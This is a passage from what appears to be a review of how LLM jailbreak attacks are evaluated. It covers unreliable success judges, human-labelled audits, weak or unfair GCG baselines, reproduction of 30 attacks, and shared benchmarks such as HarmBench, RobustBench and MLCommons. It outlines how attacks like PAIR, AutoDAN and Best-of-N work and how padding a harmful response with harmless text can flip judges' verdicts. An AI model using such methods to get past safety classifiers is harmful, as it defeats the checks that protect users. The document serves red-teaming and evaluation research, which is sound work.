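| AutoDAN (evolves prompts by genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

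Translation ranked first under the phrase list and the classifier, but last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses that the classifier's selection step picked for Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker.

No judge was consistently stricter than the others. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150. DeepInception produces fiction, so the classifier may have missed harmful content inside a story, or Qwen3-30B may have counted harmless responses as successes. Without human labels for individual responses, nobody can tell which judge was right or calculate either judge's true and false positive rates.

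The judges also did not necessarily grade the same response. When an attack produced several responses to a request, the phrase list counted a success if any of them contained no refusal phrase. The classifier graded one response selected by another model, and Qwen3-30B took the highest of its own scores. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% therefore reflects the whole judging procedure, including how it selects a response.

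Qwen3-30B judged the results, but it also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, which could have given both attacks an advantage. Persuasive rewording ranked first under this judge, but PAIR ranked sixth, so sharing a model with the judge did not guarantee a high score.

### Four judges on 596 responses

Two audits from 2026 include human labels, which Nguyen and colleagues lacked. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested HarmBench's classifier and three prompted language models on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. The majority label was harmful for 270 responses (45%). The last column of the table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on these responses according to each judge.

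| Judge | Harmful responses it found (TPR) | Share of its "successes" that were harmful | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The classifier raised too many false alarms, and the prompted models missed a large share of the harm. All three prompted models are small, and Gao did not tune the instructions, so the results give little evidence of how a leading model with careful instructions would perform. The classifier also had an advantage, because its developers had built this set of responses to check it.

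Gao recommends multiplying a reported attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of its "successes" that are real. This removes false alarms but does not restore missed successes, so the result is the true ASR multiplied by the share of real successes the judge detects. The correction works well for the classifier, lowering 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers 8.4% to 7.9%, which is even further from the true rate. Gao accepts that the correction doesn't help with judges that miss many successes.

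The audit also tested whether adding harmless text around a harmful response could change the verdict. At least one such addition reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the responses that the prompted models had correctly flagged, though the 100% figure comes from only 16 responses. The classifier changed its verdict in 3.4% of cases, but an automatic search with access to its weights fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. Two people checked 80 of the reversed verdicts and found that every response still contained the harmful material. The same polite wording that had changed the models' verdicts initially misled one of the two people in a couple of cases.

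Some jailbreaks make a model add disclaimers or educational language to its answer. A judge that reacts to that language will underrate those attacks, even if no author is cheating.

### Close to a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has far more human labels (6,642) and reaches a harsher conclusion. It used 100 HarmBench requests, five attacks and four open models. The research team labelled 2,370 responses and hired people through Labelbox to label the rest. Labellers scored responses from 1 to 5 and counted partial compliance, a 3, as harmful. They judged whether the model had tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked.

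Human raters labelled 6,642 responses, all of which the fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. They rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, so nearly four in five of these apparent successes were false positives, even by a fairly generous standard of harm. The paper reverses the percentages, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but its counts and its description of the ratings fit only the lower figure.

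The team then gave four other judges 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict didn't solve the problem, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

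These errors can change which attack looks best. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison it had the highest reported attack success rate, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

The title overstates the result, though. The judges performed like coin flips only on the responses left after another judge had removed the obvious refusals. Nobody labelled the responses that the StrongREJECT judge had marked as safe, so any successful attacks among them were not counted, and the corrected rates could be too low.

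### A checklist for every request

The audits tested general-purpose judges, which apply one set of criteria to every request. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides separate criteria for each request. It also includes a survey of 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022, chosen for their citations or for appearing at leading conferences. According to the paper, most of these studies still used phrase lists, but its table shows that fewer than half did, about as many as used GPT models as judges.

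One way to judge attacks uses 200 harmful questions, each with a checklist of things an attacker would need in the answer, such as a particular material or step. The checklists average 4.3 items. A language model checks which items appear in the response, and the score is the share it finds. The reported attack success rate (ASR) is the average score over all the questions.

The best of ten attacks averaged about 29%, although papers had claimed scores above 90% for some of them on earlier benchmarks. These figures measure different things. An attack that got 29% of every checklist would score 29% here, but might score 100% under a rule that accepts partial answers. A checklist can also fail to credit a useful answer that uses a method its writers did not think of.

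*GuidedBench* claims that its checklists cut the variance between judge models by at least 76%. When three language models scored the same responses, the average variance was about 0.043 to 0.045 with three existing judging methods and 0.0077 with checklists, a fall of about 82%. The 76% figure comes from a comparison with only the specificity rating, which is one part of StrongREJECT's score.

Part of the fall in variance comes from the scoring scale. If one of three models disagrees with the other two on a yes-or-no verdict, the variance is 2/9, or about 0.22. If it disagrees about one point on a four-point checklist, its score differs by only 0.25 and the variance is about 0.014, sixteen times smaller, even though the models have disagreed once in both cases. Agreement between models also doesn't show that their verdicts are correct.

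The human check is better evidence. Two experts labelled 700 responses and agreed with each other 93% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, the model that produced the published scores, agreed with one expert 97% of the time and with the other 95%, which is about as much agreement as one could expect from a judge, at least on these questions.

*GuidedBench* also compared judging methods on responses that looked like successes but had mostly failed. Among responses that only reworded the request, a phrase list counted 88% as successes, HarmBench's classifier 64% and the checklist method 5%. But a language model had picked out these failures, and a few of them contained some harmful information.

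### Why other tests find good judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports the results that contrast most directly with those of the two audits. It compared six judges on two collections of human-labelled responses, using the same language model for the five judges that needed one. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels for 92.3% of responses in one collection and 95.2% in the other. StrongREJECT's instructions came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

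Each collection came from a team that had also proposed one of the six judges, so it might have favoured that team's judge. JADES came first on its own team's collection, but it also beat JailMeter on the JailMeter team's collection. This kind of bias is therefore unlikely to explain JADES's lead.

Accuracy can overstate how good a judge is when most attacks fail. In the JailMeter collection, people counted only 73 of 330 responses as successes, so a judge that marked every response as a failure would be right 78% of the time. The judge from *JailbreakBench* was right 85.5% of the time, but only 65% of the responses it marked as successes really were.

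HarmBench's classifier, which appears in all three of these tests, judged 90% of the responses correctly in Gao's audit and 88% in the JADES team's collection, but did little better than chance on some of the responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The same classifier was judging different responses each time, and the hardest set left out the easy refusals that raise a judge's accuracy elsewhere.

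The formula for expected ASR shows why the share of real successes matters so much. Take a judge that finds 90% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures:

| True success rate | Expected ASR | Share of the judge's "successes" that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |

This judge looks excellent on the first set of responses. On the second, its overall accuracy is still about 95%, but most of the successes it reports are false. The second set resembles a test of a strong defence, or of an attack that makes thousands of tries and rarely succeeds. A good result on a mixed set of responses is therefore evidence that a judge is reliable on ordinary attacks, but when a paper reports a very low attack success rate (ASR), people need to read the few responses its judge flagged. They also need to read a sample of the others, because a low ASR can come from missed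 successes.

### When a defence's filter resembles the judge

A filter that blocks harmful-looking responses does nearly the same job as a judge, and if the two are similar, they tend to miss the same harmful responses.

Suppose an attack gets harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests, and a filter blocks 45 of those answers, so five get through. A judge that detects 90% of harmful answers, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, will detect four or five of them. If the judge is the same model as the filter, with the same instructions and threshold, it will detect none, because it has already classified all five as safe. The paper will then report an attack success rate of 0% when the true rate is 5%.

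The error formula still holds, but the judge's TPR on the answers that get past the filter has fallen from 90% to zero. A researcher who measured the TPR before adding the filter would not notice the drop. The filter also blocks any harmless answers that the judge would have wrongly counted as successes, so the defence gets credit for stopping attacks that had already failed.

*JailbreakBench* bars both attacks and defences from using its judge. This prevents the most obvious overlap, but different models can still make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked each of its four judges on the responses that the other three had got wrong. At least three of the four were usually wrong too, with an accuracy of 30% or less. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict, so a majority vote would not have helped.

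When an attack uses a judge's score to guide its search, the search keeps whatever raises the score, including responses that don't help the attacker. If the same judge then produces the final attack success rate (ASR), it will count those responses as successes, overstating the attack's success.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* uses a fast scoring model to guide the attack and a panel of five models from different companies to review each apparent success. A success counts only if at least four of the five agree that the response is harmful. An earlier panel of three included a model that confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it reviewed, so its vote added almost nothing. The new panel should remove many false positives, but it can't catch harmful responses that the scoring model missed, because it reviews only apparent successes.

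## Whether baselines are fair and results can be reproduced

A new attack looks better if the older attack it is compared with does badly. In jailbreak papers the older attack is often GCG, which searches automatically for a short string of text to add to a request. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) point out in *Sockpuppetting* that published attack success rates (ASRs) for GCG range from 23.7% to 88% on the same model, Llama 2 7B, and the same list of requests, AdvBench. A new attack that scored 50% could look much better or much worse than GCG, depending on which figure was used.

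### Five results for one attack

The 88% comes from the paper that introduced GCG, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The other four figures come from papers that proposed new attacks and ran GCG as a baseline: *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024), *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024), and two unrelated papers both called *AutoDAN*, one by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) and one by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023).

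| Paper | ASR | Requests and search | Steps | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 88% | One added text for 25 requests, scored on the same 25 | 500 | Any reasonable attempt to comply, sometimes decided by a person |
| *COLD-Attack* | 68% | 50 requests, a separate search for each | Up to 500 | GPT-4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 43% | All 520 requests, a separate search for each | 1,000 | Language model |
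| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues | 33% | Single requests, a separate search for each | 500 | GPT-4 |
| *AdvPrompter* | 23.7% | 312 requests, a separate search for each | GCG's published settings where possible | Long list of refusal phrases |

The 88% measures something different from the other four figures. Zou and colleagues got it by searching for one text that would work on 25 requests at once, while the other papers ran a new search for each request. When they also searched separately for each of 100 requests, they succeeded on 56%. The comparable results therefore range from 23.7% to 68%, and the highest is not the one GCG's creators reported.

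Differences between judges don't explain the remaining gap. It widens when we compare phrase-list results from the three papers that report them: 90% in *COLD-Attack*, 45% in Liu and colleagues' paper and 23.7% in *AdvPrompter*.

The number of steps doesn't explain the difference either, since Liu and colleagues ran twice as many as Zou and colleagues and got a lower rate. *AttnGCG* (2024) also used 1,000 steps, kept Llama 2's standard system prompt, and reported 46% with a GPT judge. The choice of 50 requests isn't an obvious cause of the high figure in *COLD-Attack*, since that paper's own attack scored 66% on the 50 and 67% on all 520.

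Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suspect that chance affected GCG's results, because its search is partly random. This is plausible when one text is used for every request, since a single unlucky search then spoils the results for all of them. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) optimised one text on 10 requests and tested it on the other 510. GCG's average was 26.7%. The figures beside it, 0.4% and 55.8%, appear to be the worst and best runs.

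When each request gets its own search, most of the luck averages out. If 520 independent searches each had a 45% chance of success, the overall rate would usually land within about four points of 45%. So chance can't explain the gap between 45% and 23.7%, and none of the differences in the table obviously explains it. A small coding error could, since the missing space described earlier lowered GCG's success rate by 28 points on this same model.

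### How a baseline gets weaker

A comparison can be unfair to the baseline without anyone being dishonest. Researchers look for a bug when their own method scores badly, but a bad score for the baseline looks to them like an ordinary result.

An older method's creators may have chosen its default settings for a different task, so using them in a comparison is not necessarily neutral. *AdvPrompter* adopted GCG's published settings where it could. In its tests, GCG's search for a single text to use on many requests succeeded on 0.3% of the training requests, compared with 88% in Zou and colleagues' experiment. *AdvPrompter*'s training set was larger (312 requests instead of 25), which makes the task harder, but a drop this large is still a reason to check the code.

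A baseline can also look weak because it was run for too few steps. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024) studies attacks that make a model give a fixed answer whatever the user asks. Its new method scored 90%, while a version of GCG scored 54% after 500 steps. The paper also reports results for GCG after 1,000 steps, where the new method's lead was smaller. Reporting only the 500-step result would have exaggerated the improvement.

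Stopping a baseline's search early is harder to notice. *COLD-Attack* stopped each GCG search once the model's response contained no listed refusal phrase, even if the response was useless. Every search on the Mistral model reached that point, so GCG scored 100% by the phrase list, but GPT-4 counted only 42% as real successes. The paper's new attack scored 90% with GPT-4, after GPT-4 had also picked the best of eight outputs for each request. GCG produced only one output per request.

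Researchers may also write their own version of the baseline. *Sockpuppetting* uses its own version of GCG, which stops after 100 steps without improvement and adds 10 word fragments instead of 20. For attacks meant to work on many requests, it trains on all 25 requests from the start, although Zou and colleagues had found that adding them one at a time worked better. On two of the three models, this version did little better than no attack. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis disclose these changes and ask readers to treat the results as relative to this baseline.

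Copying a baseline's result from another paper avoids running the baseline, but the result then depends on that paper's judge and requests. *COLD-Attack* compares its own 92% success rate on Llama 2 with 9.3% for PAIR, which it took from the HarmBench paper. The 92% was scored with a phrase list, while HarmBench used a much stricter procedure. With GPT-4 as the judge, COLD-Attack's rate was 66%, so at least 26 points of the apparent lead depend on the judge. PAIR would probably have scored higher with a phrase list too, since it averaged 91% under one in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of eight attacks.

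### Equal tuning and equal computation

A fair comparison gives both methods the same computation in the final test and the same effort beforehand to find good settings. A paper can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Suppose two attacks are equally good, and the success rate of each varies between settings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A team tries 20 settings for its own attack and reports the best, but runs the baseline with one ordinary setting. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the team's attack will appear about 9 points better. Giving both attacks equal computing time in the final test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the tuning is already over.

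*Sockpuppetting* introduces an attack that optimises text at the start of the model's own reply instead of in the user's prompt. The best version beat ordinary GCG by 64 points on Llama 3.1 8B, but the new attack's search took about 45 GPU-hours on that model, while GCG's took four. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis therefore also gave GCG the same long search. Over three models, this stronger baseline used 116 GPU-hours and the new attack used 119.

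The new attack was tuned in a way the baseline was not. It had failed until the team changed the opening words that the search tries to draw out of the model, but the baseline kept the standard words. The team had also run the baseline with the new words by mistake, and they helped it on at least two models. On Gemma, it matched the new attack. On Qwen, it rose from one success in 100 to 57%, though the new attack stayed ahead. (The one success may have been a failed search.) The paper is inconsistent about Llama. According to the main text, the baseline nearly caught up, but according to an appendix, the new words had almost no effect.

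Readers usually can't see how much tuning a method received. *Sockpuppetting* discloses more than most papers about the computing it used, but its total of about 450 GPU-hours leaves out development, testing and failed runs.

Computation is easier to count, although researchers still have to decide what to include. On Llama 2, *COLD-Attack* got eight outputs for each request and GCG got one, but GCG took 235 minutes per request and the new attack took 15. The comparison gives the new attack an advantage if we count outputs, but it gives GCG the advantage if we count computing time.

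*AdvPrompter* trains a language model to write attacks. Training takes about 16 hours on two GPUs for a target with seven billion parameters, and each attack afterwards takes almost no time, whereas GCG needs more than 20 minutes for every request. GCG is therefore faster for an attacker with three requests, but slower for one with thousands. On Llama 2, the best version of *AdvPrompter* succeeded on 48% of its training requests with ten tries and 23.4% with one. GCG succeeded on 23.7% with one try, so *AdvPrompter*'s whole lead comes from the nine extra tries and helps only an attacker who can make more than one.

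The automated search in *Claudini* outperformed more than 30 published methods with a fixed computing budget, which suggests that those methods were well short of the best results possible on that budget.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt by agents

GCG is only one attack, and it may be unusually delicate. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and compared the new ASRs with the published ones. One agent planned the work from the paper and any official code, a second wrote the program, and a third checked it line by line against the plan. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

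The mean deviation from the published rates was +0.26 percentage points, but high and low results cancel out in this average. One attack came out 20 points above its published rate and another 16 points below. The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, was 5.7 points. (Three of the listed differences don't match the rates beside them, and recalculating from the rates gives 5.9.) Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of their published rates, and six differed by more than 10.

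These are good results for the attacks tested, but several choices limit what they show about the rest of the literature.

Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, four of which supplied two variants each. The agents had official code for 22 of the attacks. None of the attacks needs access to a model's weights, so the study provides no evidence about GCG, which does. The paper doesn't report how many papers were eligible or list any attacks that the agents failed to rebuild.

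For each attack, the team chose one result from the paper's main table, using the newest GPT model there if it could, and matched the target model, attack settings and judge as closely as possible. It used GPT-4o in place of judges that were unavailable or impractical, including the human judges for three of the attacks. A close match therefore supports only the chosen result from each paper. Half of the published success rates were also above 90%, and even an imperfect copy of an attack that nearly always succeeds may score about the same.

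If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, a different agent looked for the cause and tried to fix the attack. The team kept the fix if the new result was at least as high as the old one. Six attacks went through this process, and their average gap from the published rates shrank from −16.2 points to −7.6. Without the fixes, the overall mean gap would have been between about −1.5 and −2 points instead of +0.26.

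Four attacks scored more than 10 points too high and weren't repaired as the low-scoring ones were, though looking for bugs after a low result is sensible. If a second pass had halved their errors too, the mean would have been about −0.8. The agents also had the published rate as a target when deciding whether to repair an attack, so the final agreement isn't a blind test. The mean of +0.26 is therefore weak evidence that the rebuilding process is unbiased, and the absolute gaps are a better guide to its accuracy.

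Some reproductions scored higher than the published results because they changed the attack. The one that scored 20 points higher used stronger retries, which made the attack more reliable than the original. This is useful evidence that the idea works, but it doesn't confirm the published number.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the official code as well. The average attack success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The largest gain for a single attack was 48.6 percentage points. The five attacks are not typical, because the team chose some of them for their unusually high results. Still, a researcher who rebuilds a baseline from its paper alone could easily end up with a much weaker attack.

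### Results that reproduce but can't be compared

*Jailbreak Foundry* mostly provides evidence about whether results reproduce, meaning that someone who repeats the original test gets about the same number. It provides less evidence about whether two results are comparable, meaning that the difference between them comes from the methods and not the tests.

PAIR had a published attack success rate (ASR) of 62%, and the rebuilt version scored 64%. TAP, a later attack that also revises its prompts in response to the model's replies, had a published ASR of 94% and scored 86% when rebuilt. Both results hold up fairly well, but they don't establish that TAP is better, because PAIR's target was GPT-4 and TAP's was GPT-4o. Replication wouldn't make the comparison between Generation Exploitation (89%) and GCG (31%) fair either. Even if both figures were reproduced exactly, Generation Exploitation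 would still have 392 responses and GCG only one.

Replicating a new method's score isn't enough to confirm that it beats the baseline. Liu and colleagues reported a 66% success rate for their attack, AutoDAN, on Llama 2, as judged by a language model, against 43% for the baseline, GCG. *COLD-Attack* later reported 66% for AutoDAN too, but 68% for GCG, which turned AutoDAN's 23-point lead into a two-point deficit.

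A comparison can also be fair even if nobody can reproduce it, for example when a team runs two attacks side by side on a commercial model that the company later withdraws.

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. TAP, which had scored 86% on GPT-4o, scored 0% on GPT-5.1. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's replies averaged 71.5%, and attacks that try many random variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, to 26.8% and 50.9%. These comparisons are much fairer than ones between separate papers, but each attack kept its original budget. PAIR, for example, used far more text per request than most of the others. Fang and colleagues accept that attack success rate alone can't rank attacks with such different budgets.

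### What a state-of-the-art claim needs

A claim to be state of the art says that a method beats every earlier one at some task. The evidence for it should meet these conditions:

- The paper defines the task, including the exact target model, the attacker's access, the requests, and whether the attacker may search afresh for each one.
- The baselines include the strongest earlier methods for that task, not just the best-known ones.
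- The authors first run each baseline in its original set-up and get close to its published result, or explain why they can't.
- Every method gets the same tuning effort, on requests that don't appear in the final test.
- Every method gets the same limits on tries and on computation. If the order changes with the budget, the paper reports results at several budgets.
- The same judge applies the same rule to every method's responses, and no rate comes from another paper's test.
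- The authors repeat the random parts of each search and use several target models, and the lead is larger than the variation between runs.
- Other researchers can get the code, settings and prompts they need to repeat the comparison.

Few teams have the resources to do all this for 30 baselines. Those that don't can often still show that a new idea works by reporting that their attack beat GCG on 100 named requests, with stated settings and equal computation.

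## What checklists and shared benchmarks fix

Many mistakes in published tests are easy to avoid once someone has pointed them out, so researchers have written checklists for authors to apply to their own work and built benchmarks that run the same test on every method.

### The 2019 checklist

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues give a long checklist for defences of image classifiers. They listed an item only if it would have exposed a flaw in several real papers. The most serious items include stating a precise threat model, testing the complete defence against attacks adapted to it, reporting accuracy when there is no attack, and releasing the code and the trained model.

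Several checks compare two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can and more. The stronger attacker should never do worse. Someone who may change each pixel by 16/255 can still make any change allowed at 8/255, so if attacks succeed less often when the limit rises, the search is missing changes that would work. Similarly, a black-box attack should never beat a white-box one, as it did with thermometer encoding, because an attacker who has the model's weights can ignore them.

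Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against the limit on how much an attacker may change an image, until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit, an attack must succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. If the success rate levels off at 90%, the attack has missed changes that would fool the classifier on the other 10% of images. Carlini and colleagues also warned that no classifier can beat random guessing once pixels may change by half their range. Five years later, the defence that Carlini criticised in 2024 was reported to do so.

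Other checks help researchers find out why an attack fails. If a defence uses randomness, they can fix the random draw to one value and attack again. If the attack still fails, it has a problem unrelated to randomness. They can also attack the same model without the defence. If the undefended model still looks robust, the attack doesn't work. If doubling the number of search steps changes the result, the original search stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

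"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" describes its checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every check, while the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not meet every item. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. The advice is sensible, but it means two careful teams may run quite different tests and get results that nobody can compare.

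### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the guide could get the evaluation wrong. They thought the main problem was that researchers had to tune their attacks afresh for every defence. Their alternative, AutoAttack, has no settings to tune. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

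- Auto-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If too few recent steps have increased the classifier's error, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.
- A second version of Auto-PGD maximises a different objective and aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
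- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps the useful ones. It needs up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The different objective deals with one cause of gradient masking. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no labels, but it can make the classifier so confident that the gradient of the usual error rounds to zero. In its simplest form, and while the classifier is still right, the new objective is

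−(highest score − second score) ÷ (highest score − third score)

With scores of 9, 6 and 3, the formula gives −3 ÷ 6, or −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the result, so it no longer hides information from the search.

Croce and Hein retested 49 models without random components. All but one scored below their published robust accuracy, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. The exception scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its developers had measured with an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also retested nine randomised models, adjusting the attacks to average over the randomness, and all nine scored below their published figures.

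The ranking of the defences changed as well. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 68.7% on CIFAR-10, over 20 points higher than the 47.0% for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it scored 36.5%, below adversarial training's 44.0%.

No single attack would have been enough. One model kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the usual objective but fell to 0% with the new one. Croce and Hein still present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

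### RobustBench

Croce and Hein then joined other researchers to build *RobustBench*, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The team normally runs the attack itself instead of accepting authors' figures. Changing the random seed moved robust accuracy by only about 0.02 points on four models, so the results are very repeatable.

The team excludes models with zero gradients and models that use randomness or run an optimisation to produce their output. Standard attacks often fail on these designs even when adversarial images are easy to find by other means, so a fixed test would overstate their robustness. The team acknowledges that the rule could discourage research on such designs.

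Each entry lists two robust accuracies, one under AutoAttack and one under the best attack anyone has reported. For the model that led the CIFAR-10 ranking in 2021, these were 66.58% and 66.56%. Another model's original paper claimed 52.4%, but its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack. The team noticed that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had lowered accuracy much more than the three gradient attacks. When they restarted it 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. They added an automatic warning for any model on which Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks.

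A high rank on a shared benchmark doesn't show that a new training method is better than the old ones, because extra training data and larger networks also raise the score. For this reason, the team labels entries that used extra data. The best entries in 2021 were still versions of adversarial training.

*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It finds that the newest robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than early ones did, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on harder data.

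A fixed attack also goes out of date as developers learn what it catches. The RobustBench team has promised to switch if a better standard attack appears. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposes one way to find a better attack, which is to have a program choose the combination of attacks. A switch need not make old results useless, since the team keeps copies of most RobustBench models and could test them again.

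### Shared tests for jailbreaks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, brought shared tests to jailbreak research. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes HarmBench as a common framework for comparing automated attacks and models' refusals, with a trained classifier as the judge. JailbreakBench fixes the requests, threat models and evaluation settings, uses a prompted language model as the judge, and requires teams to publish their attack prompts.

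Two papers that use the same benchmark have much more in common than two that each write their own test. But a success rate on HarmBench still can't be compared with one on JailbreakBench. Only 13.5% of the 200 HarmBench requests used in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* overlapped with JailbreakBench's 100. The paper also lists the lack of a common success measure as a problem that neither benchmark solves.

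Publishing a benchmark's prompts and judge lets other researchers repeat the test, but it also lets developers train their models on those prompts and attackers tune their methods to that judge.

### The MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, kept its attacks secret, though it gives approved reviewers access to the details. The 264 underlying requests come from a public set of about 12,000, so only their jailbreak versions are private.

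Maple, Yucel and colleagues chose the benchmark's attacks using a taxonomy that sorts single-prompt jailbreaks by how they work. The taxonomy has eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms, and the benchmark includes at least one attack from every category. They used only published attacks. For each one, they tried the documented settings on about 15 trial requests and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often.

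They also chose the requests by a rule. At least two of 12 models had to answer the plain request unsafely, which shows that it can produce harm. Among the requests that passed, they preferred the ones that most models handled safely, which leaves room for a jailbreak to make a difference. Two people then picked 24 requests for each of 11 types of harm.

Each model answers the plain requests and the jailbreak versions, and the main result is the difference:

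Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Across eight open-weight models, the share of safe answers fell 7.57 points, from 88.92% to 81.35%. The definition of an unsafe answer comes from a separate safety benchmark, so the people measuring the attacks did not tailor it to their own tests.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues can't tell whether these models recognised the jailbreaks, misunderstood the altered requests, or gave disguised answers that the judge failed to decode. A model that refuses anything resembling a known jailbreak would do well on this test but might not resist a new one.

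The judge is a serious weakness. On 859 responses labelled by people, most of them by one person, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses, however many were safe. It flagged 18.65% under attack. The labelled responses must have been much harder to judge than typical ones, so readers can't use those error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

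The benchmark covers only single text prompts, not conversations, images or agents. It includes no closed commercial models, and its attacks don't adapt to the model under test. One of its models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used in generating one attack and choosing settings for others, which may have made its result look worse. The results can't show a trend yet, because the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since the first version, which reported a gap of 19.8 points.

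### More than one measure

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed how 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys measured jailbreaks. They report that 20 of the 28 measured attacks by success rate alone, although their table shows 18. They proposed several other measures and applied them to 13 attacks.

Two of these concern how widely an attack works. Transfer is the success rate when prompts written for one model are tried on another. The concentration index shows if an attack's success comes from a few models. If the success rates on *N* models are α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>N</sub>, and *S* is their sum, then

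concentration = (α<sub>1</sub> ÷ *S*)² + … + (α<sub>N</sub> ÷ *S*)²

With ten models, the index is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. Xu and colleagues also measure instability between repeated runs, the cost of an attack, and how differently successful and failed prompts affect the model's internal activity. These are their results for four of the attacks:

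| Attack | Average ASR | Concentration | Instability | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 0.12 | 0.44 | 5,682 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 889 |
| DrAttack | 25.6% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 13,734 |

LLM-Adaptive and CodeAttacker had similar success rates, but LLM-Adaptive used 500 times as many tokens. Its average success rate of 57.7% is also misleading, because the attack succeeded on at least 91% of requests against six of the ten models and on 5% or less against the other four.

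Some of the new measures must be interpreted as carefully as the success rate. The instability scores appear to be the standard deviation of about ten yes-or-no results for the same question. If a share *p* of the tries succeed, the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is zero when every try succeeds or every try fails. DrAttack scored zero on nine of 12 questions, and since it usually fails, many of those zeros are probably consistent failures. DrAttack also had the highest ratio of success on new models to success on the original ones, 2.62, although its prompts worked on the new models only 11% of the time. A ratio can be high because the prompts rarely worked on the original models.

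### CASCADE's five rules

CASCADE, a September 2026 comparison of 19 attacks and 15 defences, keeps success rate as its main measure of attacks but restricts how researchers may compare them. It sets five rules:

1. Every attacker has the same powers. Here they can send only a single prompt, and they see only the model's text.
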